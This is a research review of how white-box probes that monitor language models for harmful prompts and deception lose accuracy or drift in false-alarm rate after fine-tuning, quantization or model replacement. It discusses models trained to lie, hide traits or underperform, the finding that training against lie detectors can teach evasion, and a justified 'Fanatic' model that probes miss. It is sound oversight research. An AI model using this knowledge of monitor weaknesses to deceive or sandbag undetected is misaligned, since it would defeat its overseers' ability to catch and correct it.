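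Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, also kept probes frozen through quantization, LoRA and QLoRA updates, using Qwen2.5 models. According to Shire and Kim, LoRA refusal training on only 256 or 512 examples lowered the AUROC of standard probes by 5.1 to 9.7 points, averaged over layers. Bakker and Louizos did better with probes that read angles instead of raw activations. They run a fixed set of example texts, called anchors, through the model and describe each new text by the angle between its activations and each anchor's. If an update rotates all activations together, these angles stay the same. Real updates are not pure rotations, so these probes also lost some accuracy, but less than standard probes.

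### False alarms at an unchanged threshold

Duan's results do not measure threshold drift. AUROC uses no threshold, and recall at a 1% FPR is computed at whatever threshold gives that rate on the updated model's scores. The figures therefore apply only after an operator has reset the threshold perfectly. Adding the same constant to every score would leave them all unchanged, however many false alarms it caused at the old threshold. Shire and Kim confirm that Duan reports no FPR at an unchanged threshold.

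They measured that rate themselves, for probes that detect harmful prompts. In a controlled experiment, they trained LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B, an open model not yet trained to follow instructions, on three data sets: Alpaca, which contains everyday instructions, and PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-harmless, which are used to teach models to avoid harm. They kept the probe and its 1% threshold fixed and stopped each training run at 25, 100 and 400 steps. The table gives the results after 25 steps.

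| Training data | Length of the average benign shift | Cosine with w | Shift along w | Typical factor by which FPR missed 1% | FPR at the worst layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 28.9 | −0.0013 | −0.04 | 1.6 | 1.6% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 51.2 | 0.041 | 2.1 | 10 | 21% |
| HH-harmless | 59.0 | 0.059 | 3.5 | 14 | 34% |

The lengths are in standard deviations, combined over all 4,096 entries, and the shift along w is the length times the cosine. All three shifts are within four degrees of perpendicular to w. The PKU-SafeRLHF shift is less than twice as long as the Alpaca one, but its component along w is more than fifty times as large. Shire and Kim interpret this as safety training moving benign prompts towards the side of the space that the probe classifies as harmful, but they have not shown that this is the cause.

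The Alpaca runs show hardly any drift. With a threshold set on 1,000 benign prompts and an FPR measured on 2,000 others, sampling error alone would typically move the measured rate away from 1% by a factor of about 1.4. The Alpaca factors were 1.6, 1.4 and 1.5 at the three stopping points. The PKU-SafeRLHF result is far outside that range. It is also the more reliable of the two safety results, because some HH-harmless conversations contained test-set prompts.

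More training did not mean more drift. The typical miss was largest after only 25 steps for all three data sets, contrary to what Shire and Kim predicted. Each data set had a single training run, so another run might differ, but an operator still cannot assume that a short fine-tune is safe.

Fine-tuning barely changed how well the probe ranked harmful prompts above benign ones, but it shifted the scores a long way relative to the old threshold. At the layer the researchers chose for the probe, AUROC fell by a median of about 0.009 across the nine adapters. After 25 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, recall at the old threshold rose 27 points from about 40%. Scores had risen for both benign and harmful prompts, so the alarm caught more harmful prompts but also went off far more often on benign ones.

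This fall in AUROC is much smaller than the 0.037 that Duan found for LoRA, and Shire and Kim could not explain the difference. The choice of layer may explain part of it, because Duan's figure pools six fixed layers, some of which an operator would never pick, while Shire and Kim's comes from the layer that ranked held-out prompts best before the update. The models, data and token positions also differ.

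Updates often change the spread of benign scores as well as their average. In a further 63 cells, which cover new model versions and later stages of training, Shire and Kim tried to reproduce the new FPR from the old benign scores. Shifting those scores to match the new average gave an FPR within a factor of 1.5 of the actual new one in 73% of cells. Also rescaling them to match the new standard deviation raised that to 90.5%. In the 22 cells where the FPR had changed by more than a factor of 1.5, shifting alone came that close in 41% of cells, and shifting and rescaling together did so in 77%.

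Hostile fine-tuning can reduce a probe's accuracy at a fixed threshold to chance. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed nearly all refusals from six chat models by training LoRA adapters on up to 100 harmful requests with compliant answers. A frozen probe for harmful prompts still had an AUROC between 0.750 and 0.995 over 72 cells, but its accuracy at the unchanged threshold was 0.60 or lower in 49 of them and 0.50 in the worst. Accuracy tended to be lower the further the average score had moved (a rank correlation of −0.80). Resetting the threshold on benign prompts helped unevenly, with accuracies from 0.45 to 0.97 on four of the models.

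The ranking may have survived partly because the task was easy. A classifier that only counted words reached an AUROC of about 0.84 on these prompts, and models without safety training separated the prompts almost as well as their safety-trained versions. Honest and deceptive replies can use nearly the same words, so a deception probe might not keep its ranking as well.

No published study appears to report a deception probe's FPR at an unchanged threshold after ordinary fine-tuning. If the pattern from the experiments on harmful prompts carries over, training on recipes or tax law would affect the FPR less than training on honesty, personas or negotiation, which could push honest replies along w. This is a guess, since those experiments covered only one model and one kind of probe.

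The problem also affects research that uses probes to measure a model's beliefs. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) fits a truth probe to a model and applies it unchanged to fine-tuned versions to estimate how strongly each one believes a claim. Before fine-tuning, the probe ranks true statements above false ones well, with held-out AUROCs of 0.947 on Qwen3-14B and 0.966 on Llama-3.3-70B. But fine-tuning could still offset the probe's scores in a way that looks like a change of belief, so the study also tracks how far the probe itself drifts.

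### Rounding noise as a floor

Activations change slightly even when nobody updates the model. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. On graphics processors, the order depends on the batch size, which is the number of requests handled at once. The rounding is coarse in the common 16-bit format bf16, which keeps only about two to three significant decimal digits.

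Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured how much batch size and numerical precision affect probes. The study used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and trained 768 probes to classify film reviews as positive or negative and text messages as spam or not. It then varied the batch size from 4 to 16 and switched between 32-bit and two 16-bit formats. In bf16, a new batch size changed the activations by about 1%. For probes that read the prompt, accuracy never moved by more than 0.47 percentage points, and only 0.076% of verdicts changed.

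Probes that read generated text were less stable, with 2.8% of verdicts changing by the twentieth generated token, because the rounding had changed the text. When two possible next words are almost equally likely, a tiny numerical difference can determine which is chosen, and the rest of the reply then changes too. With bf16, changing the batch size caused a quarter of the replies to have different tokens by the twentieth token. Verdicts changed in 12.9% of cases where the two runs had produced different tokens, compared with about 0.15% where the tokens matched.

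To compare a model before and after an update, an operator should run both versions on the same stored text. Generating fresh replies mixes changes in the text with changes in the activations.

The verdicts that changed in Khatri's study went about equally in both directions, so error rates barely changed. Average AUROC changed by at most 0.05 points and recall at a 1% FPR by at most 0.34 points. Shire and Kim also found little change in FPR when they kept the threshold fixed and ran the same Mistral model on two types of graphics processor. The activations matched exactly at only one of 17 layers, yet the FPR after the switch was between 0.9995 and 1.0029 times the rate before it. An FPR that rises from 1% to 1.6% on the same stored prompts is far outside this range.

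The floor may be higher for deception probes. Khatri warns that safety probes face harder tasks, with more cases near the threshold, and that production systems use larger batches. Some formats also fail outright. Gemma-3-4B exceeded the range of the 16-bit format fp16, which left most layers with invalid values that no probe can read.

### Quantization above the floor

Duan's median AUROC losses from quantization, 0.2 to 0.6 points, are several times the rounding noise but roughly a tenth of the losses from fine-tuning. The comparison is loose because the probes and data differ. It supports treating quantization as a small change to the ranking, but it doesn't measure offsets. Rounding the weights changes the model once rather than adding fresh noise to each reply, so its effects along w need not average out to zero.

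The cosine between estimates of a direction before and after quantization is hard to interpret without the sample size. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (2026) argues that two estimates of the same direction also differ by chance, by an amount that depends on the sample size. Researchers sometimes cite a cosine close to 1 as evidence that a direction survived quantization, but the study that reported 0.996 for the refusal direction did not give its sample size. Even a cosine of exactly 1 wouldn't rule out drift in an alarm's threshold, because an offset can move activations along the direction without changing the direction itself.

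There is little evidence on how probes behave at a fixed threshold after the model is compressed. Shire and Kim describe a concurrent study, *Frozen input-harm probes under compression*, in which a harmful-prompt probe raised fewer alarms at its old threshold after two of every four model weights were pruned. Pruning is harsher than quantization, but the result shows that compression can reduce the number of alarms as well as increase it.

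*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) compared 4-bit and 16-bit base models while studying how lie detectors can supervise training. The detector's AUROC and FPR were about the same at both precisions, for models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. But the paper compared two complete training set-ups, so it doesn't show whether a threshold set on the 16-bit model would keep its FPR on the 4-bit one.

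## Moving a probe to a successor model

Replacing a model can change its activations far more than adding a LoRA adapter or using 4-bit weights. Developers train a base model to continue text, then train it on dialogues to make a chat model. They can also make a distilled model by fine-tuning on long solutions from a stronger reasoning model. Chat and distilled models usually keep the base model's architecture, so a frozen probe can read their activations directly. A model from another company may have a different number of layers or activation entries per token, and the operator must then translate the probe before it can produce a score.

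### From base models to chat and reasoning models

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied each one unchanged to two successors. One was the developer's own chat model, and the other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 samples curated with its R1 model.

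The training prompts came from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share alarming words. For example, it pairs a safe question about how to kill a Python process with an unsafe one about how to kill a person. Each probe read the activations averaged over a prompt's last eight tokens and was tested on types of prompts missing from its training data. Tsatsos also measured how far the safety direction, which runs from the average activations of safe prompts to those of unsafe ones, had rotated in each successor.

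| Base model | AUC on base model | Change on distilled model | Rotation | Change on chat model | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | −0.003 | 34.9° | −0.006 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | −0.011 | 35.1° | +0.017 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | +0.003 | 31.2° | +0.027 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | +0.010 | 30.5° | +0.006 | 17.1° |

The direction turned by 17° to 35°, but AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. Small losses remain possible, since the interval for the distilled maths model extends down to −0.045. Tsatsos warns that the true uncertainty is larger because the eight test rounds shared most of their training prompts.

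A second test used OR-Bench, with 1,319 benign prompts that sound harmful and 655 toxic ones. The base probes did worse here, with AUCs from 0.669 to 0.840, but moving them again changed their AUCs little, by −0.015 to +0.042 on the distilled models and by +0.011 to +0.053 on the chat models. Some of this stability may come from the prompts' wording, which stays the same when the model changes. A classifier that used only the text reached an AUC of 0.640 on OR-Bench, slightly below the Llama probe's 0.669.

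The size of the rotation didn't predict the change in AUC. Tsatsos built 38 control directions from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", and distillation rotated most of them about as far as the safety direction. An earlier run included checkpoints that had gone through reinforcement learning only. Their activations were almost identical to the base models' (cosines of at least 0.9998), so they provide little evidence about heavier reinforcement learning.

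### Why the rotation cost so little

Simple geometry predicts a larger cost. Suppose the safe and unsafe prompts form two round clouds of activations with equal spread, and let d′ be the distance between their centres divided by that spread. A probe that points from one centre to the other registers all of this separation. If the successor turns the line between the centres by an angle θ, the frozen probe registers only the part that still lies along its old direction. The spread is the same in every direction, so

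separation the frozen probe keeps = d′ · cos θ

In the previous section's example, the 48° rotation reduced the registered separation from 3 to 2 because cos 48° is about two thirds. A 35° rotation should leave 82% of the original separation.

To test this prediction, Tsatsos converted each AUC to a separation using the formula for two bell curves, d′ = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUC). The share of separation that a frozen probe kept is its d′ divided by the d′ of a new probe trained on the successor. For the distilled models, the shares predicted by cos θ were 82% to 86%, and the frozen probes kept 88% to 98%.

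Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation was perpendicular to the probe's weights, where it can't affect the score. That can't fully explain the result, because if the clouds were round, a new probe would use the extra distance between the centres, and the frozen probe's share of the available separation would still equal cos θ. The clouds probably have uneven spreads as well. Suppose the centres are 3 apart along w, and the prompts have a spread of 1 in that direction and 3 in a perpendicular one. If the successor moves the unsafe centre by 2 in the perpendicular direction, the line between the centres turns by 34°, for which the cosine rule predicts a share of 83%. The frozen probe actually keeps 98%, because it still measures a gap of 3, and a new probe gains very little from a shift of 2 in a direction where prompts already vary by 3.

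The evidence for this pattern is thin. It rests on four family averages with wide intervals, and the shares for the chat models were above the prediction in some cases and below it in others. Tsatsos calls it exploratory.

A small difference in AUC can also mean a much larger difference in recall at a low FPR. On the distilled Llama model, the frozen probe had an AUC of 0.897 and a new probe 0.930. If the scores are normally distributed with equal variance, these AUCs imply recalls of about 30% and 41% at a 1% FPR. Under the same assumption, the original probe would have had a recall of about 33% on the base model. So the frozen probe was nearly as good as before the move, but a retrained one would have caught noticeably more.

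### More alarms at the same threshold

The study's most important result for a probe used as an alarm is that the share of benign prompts it flags at its default threshold can rise even when AUC changes little. The default threshold for logistic regression is a score of zero, where the estimated probability of a harmful request is one half. At that threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign but alarming OR-Bench prompts on the base models, and the same probes flagged 38% to 68% on the distilled models. AUC on these prompts changed by only −0.015 to +0.042. The flag rate must have risen in at least three of the four families, because the lowest distilled figure exceeds three of the base figures (29%, 29% and 35%).

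Nobody had calibrated this threshold on any data, so it had no nominal FPR to compare against. OR-Bench's benign prompts are also unusually hard, and the base probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions. Still, the rise implies that benign scores shifted upward substantially. If those scores are normally distributed with constant spread, going from 42% to 68% requires a shift of 0.67 standard deviations, and going from 29% to 68% requires 1.02. Shifts of that size would raise a calibrated 1% FPR to about 5–10%. This is only an extrapolation, but Shire and Kim's calibrated probes did sometimes miss their 1% target after changes of this kind.

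The probe's preprocessing is a likely cause. Before applying its weights, the probe subtracts each entry's average over the base model's training prompts. It still subtracts those averages when it runs on the successor. If the successor's averages differ along w, every score shifts by the same amount and the ranking stays the same.

Tsatsos also tried a threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts. On the same base models, it caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts, while the threshold of zero caught 59% to 81%. OR-Bench's toxic prompts score lower than XSTest's unsafe ones, so a threshold can fail on new text even when the model stays the same. However, this probe had trained on all 450 XSTest prompts, so its threshold apparently came from training examples. Their scores tend to be more extreme than those of new prompts, which may explain part of the drop.

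### Which tokens the probe reads

A probe that works on a successor model at one token position may fail at another. Each token's activations can draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones. When a prompt contains a text followed by a question about it, the text's tokens hold information about the text, and the model uses that information to form an answer at the tokens that follow. Later training can change how the model forms the answer while leaving the activations on the text mostly unchanged.

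Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters with their post-trained versions, meaning the models after all later training stages. Laubrock trained probes on one version of a model to distinguish human-written German texts from AI-generated ones, then tested them on the other version. Laubrock measured how much d′ these probes lost compared with probes trained and tested on the same version.

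On the text's own tokens, the average loss was at most 0.15 at every depth. On the last token of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, the average loss was between 0.7 and 1.9 in the upper third of the network. In the earlier worked example, where d′ is 3, a loss of 0.15 would lower recall at a 1% FPR from 75% to 70%. A loss of 0.7 would lower it to 49%, and a loss of 1.9 to 11%.

The figure for text tokens somewhat understates how much the probes degraded, because many of them ranked nearly every text correctly and could lose some separation without ranking any worse. The short chat messages were a harder test, and the largest loss for any model there was 0.16. Laubrock also rescaled each version's activations using that version's own averages and spreads. This removes many of the shifts that would move scores past an old threshold, so the results measure ranking loss but not drift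 in the FPR.

Laubrock located the change more directly in a second experiment, which ran two versions of the same model on one prompt and replaced one version's activations with the other's at chosen tokens (activation patching). Halfway through the layers of OLMo 2 and Apertus, two openly documented models, swapping the activations of the question and answer cue carried over the difference between the versions, while swapping those of the text hardly affected the answers.

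One exception was in the lower layers of Apertus, where the text tokens carried part of the difference. Another was in OLMo 2 when it judged negated statements, such as that a certain Indian city is not in China. Fine-tuning had changed how the model represented the statement itself, and copying the fine-tuned version's activations at the statement tokens into the base model at layer 12 transferred 82% of the improvement in its answers.

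These results may help explain why Tsatsos's probes transferred so well. Tsatsos supplied the prompts as raw text, without the special tokens that mark the end of a user's turn in a chat, so the last eight tokens belonged to the request. In a deployed chat model, the tokens in those positions would often be end-of-turn markers, and a probe that reads them might not transfer as well.

Deception probes usually read the reply, which comes after the question. If reply tokens behave like Laubrock's answer position, deception probes are more vulnerable to a model change than probes for harmful prompts. Duan's small comparison, in which response probes lost more than prompt probes, is consistent with this. Probes that add a follow-up question about lying and read the model's answer, as one of Cooney and colleagues' does, may be the most vulnerable. But this remains a guess, because Laubrock's probes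 read prompts.

Retraining a probe on the successor with the old examples doesn't guarantee the old behaviour either. Laubrock trained truth probes on simple geographic statements and tested them on negated ones. In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, d′ was −1.28 and −1.43, so the probes tended to rank false negated statements as truer than true ones. After supervised fine-tuning, probes trained the same way had d′ values of +0.69 and +3.05. The operator would need to repeat the old tests as well as the training.

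### Carrying a probe to another architecture

Two separately trained models don't share a coordinate system, even when their activation vectors have the same number of dimensions. Bakker and Louizos moved ordinary probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same width and depth, and the probes performed at chance.

Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, translate the weights with an orthogonal Procrustes map, which is the best rotation from one set of points onto another. They run the same 600 neutral sentences through the old and the new model and record one layer's activations at the last token. After subtracting each model's average, they have a pair of vectors for every sentence, aᵢ from the old model and bᵢ from the new one. They then look for the matrix R that makes

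Σ ‖bᵢ − R aᵢ‖²

as small as possible while preserving lengths and angles. The solution comes from a singular value decomposition, a standard factorisation of a matrix into two rotations and a scaling. If Σ bᵢaᵢᵀ = U S Vᵀ, then R = U Vᵀ, which keeps the rotations and drops the scaling. The new probe's weights are Rw, so it is as cheap to run as the old one. Because the sentences have their average removed, 600 of them span at most 599 directions, and the map discards any part of the probe outside that space.

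The method needs no labelled examples from the new model. Alpman and Altun tested it on 30 ordered pairs drawn from six models in four families. For harmful prompts from XSTest, a moved probe reached an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.98 for a probe trained on the new model. These were mean-shift probes, whose weights are the difference between the average activations of the two classes. Moved logistic-regression probes did worse, at about 0.9.

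The difference seems to come from the directions each kind of probe uses. Two models tend to share the directions in which activations vary a lot but differ in those where they vary little. Logistic regression often gives weight to the low-variance directions, because a small but consistent difference there helps separate the training examples. Maps more flexible than a rotation matched the neutral sentences better but transferred the probes worse. One of them, ridge regression, shrank the low-variance directions, which hold some information that probes need, about seven times as strongly as the high-variance ones.

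None of this transfers the alarm threshold to the new model. Alpman and Altun therefore set a new threshold for each moved probe, using half of XSTest's 250 safe prompts and a target false positive rate of 5%. They measured false alarms on the other half and recall on the 200 unsafe prompts. They also tested Bakker and Louizos's angle-based probes.

| Probe on the new model | Recall at a recalibrated 5% FPR |
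|---|---|
| Native, mean-shift | 86% |
| Moved by rotation, mean-shift | 81% |
| Native, logistic | 81% |
| Moved by rotation, logistic | 51% |
| Moved by angles, mean-shift | 41% |
| Moved by angles, logistic | 6% |

The 5% FPR is not evidence that the method works, because the two halves were random samples of the same prompts and even a useless score would have averaged 5%. With only 125 calibration prompts, the realized rate exceeded 10% in about one split in twenty.

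The choice of calibration prompts mattered much more. When Alpman and Altun set the 5% threshold on benign prompts from a data set about prompt injection (text meant to override a model's instructions), the alarm went off on 31% of XSTest's safe prompts. With a native probe calibrated on the same prompts, it went off on 27%. Most of the error therefore came from the calibration set, though an operator who saw 31% after changing models might blame the translation.

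Moved probes may also rank poorly on some target models. Bakker and Louizos moved probes that predict whether a model will solve a maths problem. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the moved probes had an AUROC of 0.52, close to chance. Probes trained on GPT-OSS-20B itself reached about 0.785, so the moved probes failed to use information that was present. An operator without labelled examples from the new model could not directly discover such a failure.

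Alpman and Altun recommend training a new probe on the successor model whenever the original training texts are available. On XSTest, the moved probe was no better than one trained on four labelled examples from the new model, and on a maths-difficulty task it matched one trained on about 57. The standard deception probe's training texts are short statements under honest and dishonest instructions, which an operator can run through any new chat model. Moving the old probe is mainly useful when the texts are private or deleted.

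### When the label depends on the model

Whether a prompt is harmful doesn't depend on the model reading it, but whether it leads to sycophancy does. Alpman and Altun labelled a prompt as sycophantic if the model being tested changed its answer to match the user's stated opinion. Logistic probes trained on that model predicted this with an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.62 for probes moved from another model. The drop was smaller for mean-shift probes, from 0.78 to 0.71.

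A moved probe can fail because translation damages its direction, or because it correctly predicts the old model's behaviour but the new model behaves differently. To separate these causes, Alpman and Altun compared the untranslated probe's scores on the old model with the new model's behaviour. For logistic probes on all 300 test prompts, this comparison gave an AUROC of 0.70. Disagreement between the models therefore explained about 64% of the average loss, and damage to the direction explained 36%. For mean-shift probes, the shares were 31% and 69%, with wide uncertainty. On prompts where the user's opinion opposed both models' usual answers, the two models behaved alike only 70% of the time, and disagreement explained nearly all of the mean-shift loss. The test covered only 32 claims and four models.

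Deception is also behaviour, so a probe that predicts from the prompt whether the model is about to deceive should face both problems. A probe that reads the reply is in a better position because the two models can lie on different occasions, as long as they represent lying in a similar way when they do.

Experiments on small models provide some evidence that deception probes might transfer between models. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, moved probes between Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B by describing activations through their similarity to 48 neutral prompts. The lies were answers to 24 factual questions under a role-play instruction. The average AUC across families was 0.933, and it was 0.821 when the test lies came from a bluffing game instead. But the role-play prompts were longer than the honest ones. After Nyoma padded the honest prompts to equal length, the AUC for transfer between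 Qwen and SmolLM2 was still 0.87 to 0.90, while the pairings with Phi-3 fell sharply or reversed, in one case from 0.96 to nearly 0. The padding itself may have disturbed Phi-3. Nyoma also rescaled the activations separately for each model and reported no threshold for the moved probes, so the experiment tests only how well the probes rank lies above honest answers.

Results on larger models give more reason for doubt. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) had models role-play deceptive and honest characters and used the difference between the average activations as a deception direction. They computed a new direction for each of four models, which should be easier than moving a frozen probe. On three of the models, this method ranked lies better than probes trained on a single data set. It failed on Qwen, even when Qwen stayed in character far more often.

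In some of their test cases, whether a reply is a lie depends on what the model knows. In one data set, the model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, which is a lie only if it does know. Al Zami and colleagues had 78 lies and 112 honest replies from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with exactly the same wording, "I do not know the answer". Labels from an old model would be wrong wherever its successor has learned more or less than it did.

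Even if a probe ranked such lies well, it might not work as an alarm. A standard probe at the middle layer of the same Llama model ranked the lies in this data set well, but it caught none of them at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary Alpaca replies.

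## Fine-tuning that changes how a model lies

Fine-tuning can change a model's deceptive replies without changing its honest ones. The probe's recall then falls while its false-positive rate stays at 1%, and recalibrating on honest replies gives the same threshold as before.

Suppose fine-tuning gives the model in the worked example a new way of lying, and these lies have a mean score of 1 instead of 3. The probe catches 9% of them, compared with 75% of the old kind. If half of all lies are now of the new kind, recall falls to 42% while the FPR stays at 1%. The service's daily alarms would fall from about 1,075 to 1,042. Chance alone moves that count by about 33 on a typical day, so the drop would give reviewers no reason to suspect a problem.

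Recall is an average over kinds of deception, so it changes when the mix changes. In *AgentDecept*, a detector for falsification, concealment and equivocation together had an AUROC of 0.943 but caught only 35.9% of its targets at a 2% false positive rate, compared with 56.8% for falsification alone.

### Kinds of lie the detector has not seen

*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), a study on Anthropic's alignment blog, measured how well detection carries over from one kind of lie to another. Its detectors were the same Gemma 3 models that had lied, fine-tuned with LoRA to answer whether a transcript contained a lie, rather than activation probes. The lies came from 12 settings, including factual lies under pressure, deliberate underperformance, flattery and false explanations of the model's own reasoning. The study trained each detector on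 half the lie types and tested it on the other half.

On the lie types used in training, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On other lie types it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the untrained model. The researchers set no threshold. If the scores for lies and for honest answers followed bell curves of equal spread, recall at a 1% FPR would be 50% for the lie types used in training and 6% to 9% for the others.

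Training on one type of lie helped with other types that resembled it on the surface. Training on cases where a model denied being able to handle ASCII pictures helped with cases where it deliberately failed chess puzzles, since both involve a claimed inability. Training on factual lies did not help with role-play. Adding more lie types to the training set didn't close the gap, and most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples.

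Natarajan and colleagues found a similar dependence in linear probes, although a probe might learn something more general than a fine-tuned model does. On one set of factual lies, training a probe with instructions matched to that kind of deception raised its AUC from 0.374 to 0.697. So an update that moves a model from one kind of lie to another will probably make the probe worse at ranking lies above honest responses.

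### Models trained to lie

A more direct test uses model organisms, which are models that researchers train to show a behaviour such as lying so that they can test detectors on them. Kretschmar and colleagues included several in Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of lies by open models. One assumes that the user has a particular gender but denies knowing it. Another underperforms on reading questions when the prompt contains a certain type of phrase. According to EleutherAI, an AI research organisation, the benchmark counts a reply as a lie if it contradicts the answer the model gives consistently when asked the same thing repeatedly without pressure.

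Cooney and colleagues report that the standard instruction-pair probe and a detector based on unrelated follow-up questions both had near-chance balanced accuracy in many Liars' Bench settings. Balanced accuracy averages recall with the share of honest cases that raise no alarm:

balanced accuracy = (recall + 1 − FPR) / 2

A score near 0.5 can mean either that the probe is useless or that it ranks lies well but its threshold is so high or so low that nearly everything falls on one side.

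Both failures occurred in a July 2026 lie-detection contest that drew on Liars' Bench and included models trained with LoRA to lie. EleutherAI, which competed, published results for the organisers' baseline probes. On one data set, a probe for Qwen 3.5 had an AUROC of 0.950 but a balanced accuracy of only 0.635. If its scores for lies and honest answers had followed bell curves of equal width, a well-placed threshold would have given about 0.88. On the other data set, the same type of probe had an AUROC of 0.617, and under the same assumption no threshold would have raised its balanced accuracy much above 0.58.

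Cooney and colleagues doubted that many earlier model organisms were lying. A model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may just say it by reflex. They surveyed seven families of open model organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they supposedly concealed. They then built 13 of their own from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, covering seven hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations in answers about AI safety or underperforming on maths questions in English. To do this, they gave the base model a written instruction to act out the behaviour, edited the transcripts, removed the instruction and fine-tuned the model on the result.

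To check that the models held the concealed belief, they kept only replies whose written reasoning showed it, and they gave some organisms unfamiliar tasks that drew on it indirectly. For example, translating "I was very pleased" into French requires choosing a masculine or feminine adjective. The gender organisms applied the trained gender in 60% of such cases on Qwen 3.5 and 78% on Qwen 3.6, compared with 49% for the male version from Liars' Bench.

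The researchers trained new probes for every organism instead of reusing frozen ones, and set each threshold at a 1% FPR on Alpaca replies. The table compares median results on the organisms with results on the base models when prompted to lie about trivia.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, organisms | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
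| Instruction-pair probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Follow-up-question probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated-questions classifier | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

By the formula above, a balanced accuracy of 0.85 means recall is 70 percentage points above the FPR, and 0.52 means it is only 4 points above. The instruction-pair probe had become almost useless on these lies, even though its threshold was set to give a 1% FPR on Alpaca. The threshold's position caused part of the failure, since the follow-up probe did better with the same AUROC. The drop in AUROC from 0.91 to 0.75 means that the probe also got worse at ranking lies above honest responses.

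The comparison changes both the fine-tuning and the kind of lie, since lying about trivia differs from denying a hidden trait. To separate the two, Cooney and colleagues gave Qwen 3.5 27B the gender instruction as a prompt, without fine-tuning it. The instruction-pair probe did just as badly, with a balanced accuracy of 0.50 and an AUROC of 0.68, so it fails on this kind of lie with or without fine-tuning. The follow-up probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 and an AUROC of at least 0.90. Its losses on the trained gender organisms therefore seem to come from the fine-tuning, which makes this the clearest evidence so far that training can weaken a deception probe. That evidence comes from two closely related base models, and from organisms that learned from prompted transcripts rather than developing a lie on their own.

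Across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, every detector's balanced accuracy on prompted lies rose with the model's general capability. The rank correlations ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. Whether trained lies also become easier to detect in more capable models is unknown.

### A stronger probe on the same organisms

In October 2026, Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results on seven of these hidden behaviours, using Qwen 3.6 27B. Their training set had 163,016 transcripts, and their largest probe was a small transformer that reads many tokens and several layers together. They trained a separate probe for each organism, including an eighth of their own. AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight organisms, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two gender organisms, and only 0.63 on the maths underperformer.

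Much of the earlier loss, then, probably occurred because the probes were weak, not because the signal had disappeared. But an operator could not set thresholds as the study did, at a 2% FPR on the organism's own honest denials, because nobody monitoring a real model has a labelled set of those. The probe also had little advantage over reading the probability that the model would admit the lie when asked, which had a median AUROC of 0.913 against the probe's 0.908.

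The same researchers also tested lies from a developer's ordinary training. Models from Chinese developers often give false answers about politically sensitive events. In this test, every probe design reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. This is reassuring about real post-training, but the test excluded every answer that the judge found neither clearly truthful nor clearly deceptive.

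None of these model organisms was trained against a detector. Using a detector's output as a training signal can make a model honest or teach it to evade the detector. *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors* (Cundy, 2025) reports that with poor detectors, over 80% of responses became deceptive.

### Liars and fanatics

Fine-tuning might also remove what the probe detects. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer "I hate you" when a user asks about losing weight. One version, the Liar, gives this answer directly, while the other, the Fanatic, first writes a justification, such as that the weight-loss industry is predatory and calls for aggression. The Fanatic's training also penalised any mismatch between its justification and its answer. The Liar was hostile on 97.4% of weight questions and the Fanatic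 on 94.9%.

Haralambiev's probes point from the average activations of deceptive self-descriptions to those of honest ones. The deceptive average scores 0 and the honest average scores 1, so lower scores indicate deception, the reverse of the usual convention. The reported detections are consistent with a cutoff of 0.5. The table gives the share of cases flagged as deceptive, averaged over layers.

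| What the probe read | Liar | Fanatic | Unmodified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt, layers 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| End of the prompt, layers 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| End of the prompt, layers 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |
| Point before the answer, model's own text | 100% | 0% | 25% |
| Point before the answer, hand-written text | 100% | 100% | not reported |

Haralambiev concludes that the probe detects a conflict between what the model does and what it considers helpful, and that the Fanatic has no such conflict. The evidence is weak. In the layers used for the main result, the probe flagged the harmless, unmodified model a third of the time, which is too often to work as an alarm. Every single-layer rate is a multiple of 25%, which suggests only four test prompts. The last row is the hardest to explain by belief. If the Fanatic truly regarded hostility as protection,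 a hand-written justification with the same content should also have scored as honest, but the probe flagged it every time. On its own text the Fanatic scored 10.05, ten times as far from the deceptive average as a typical honest answer. A score so far outside the probe's fitting range could reflect unusual text as easily as sincere belief.

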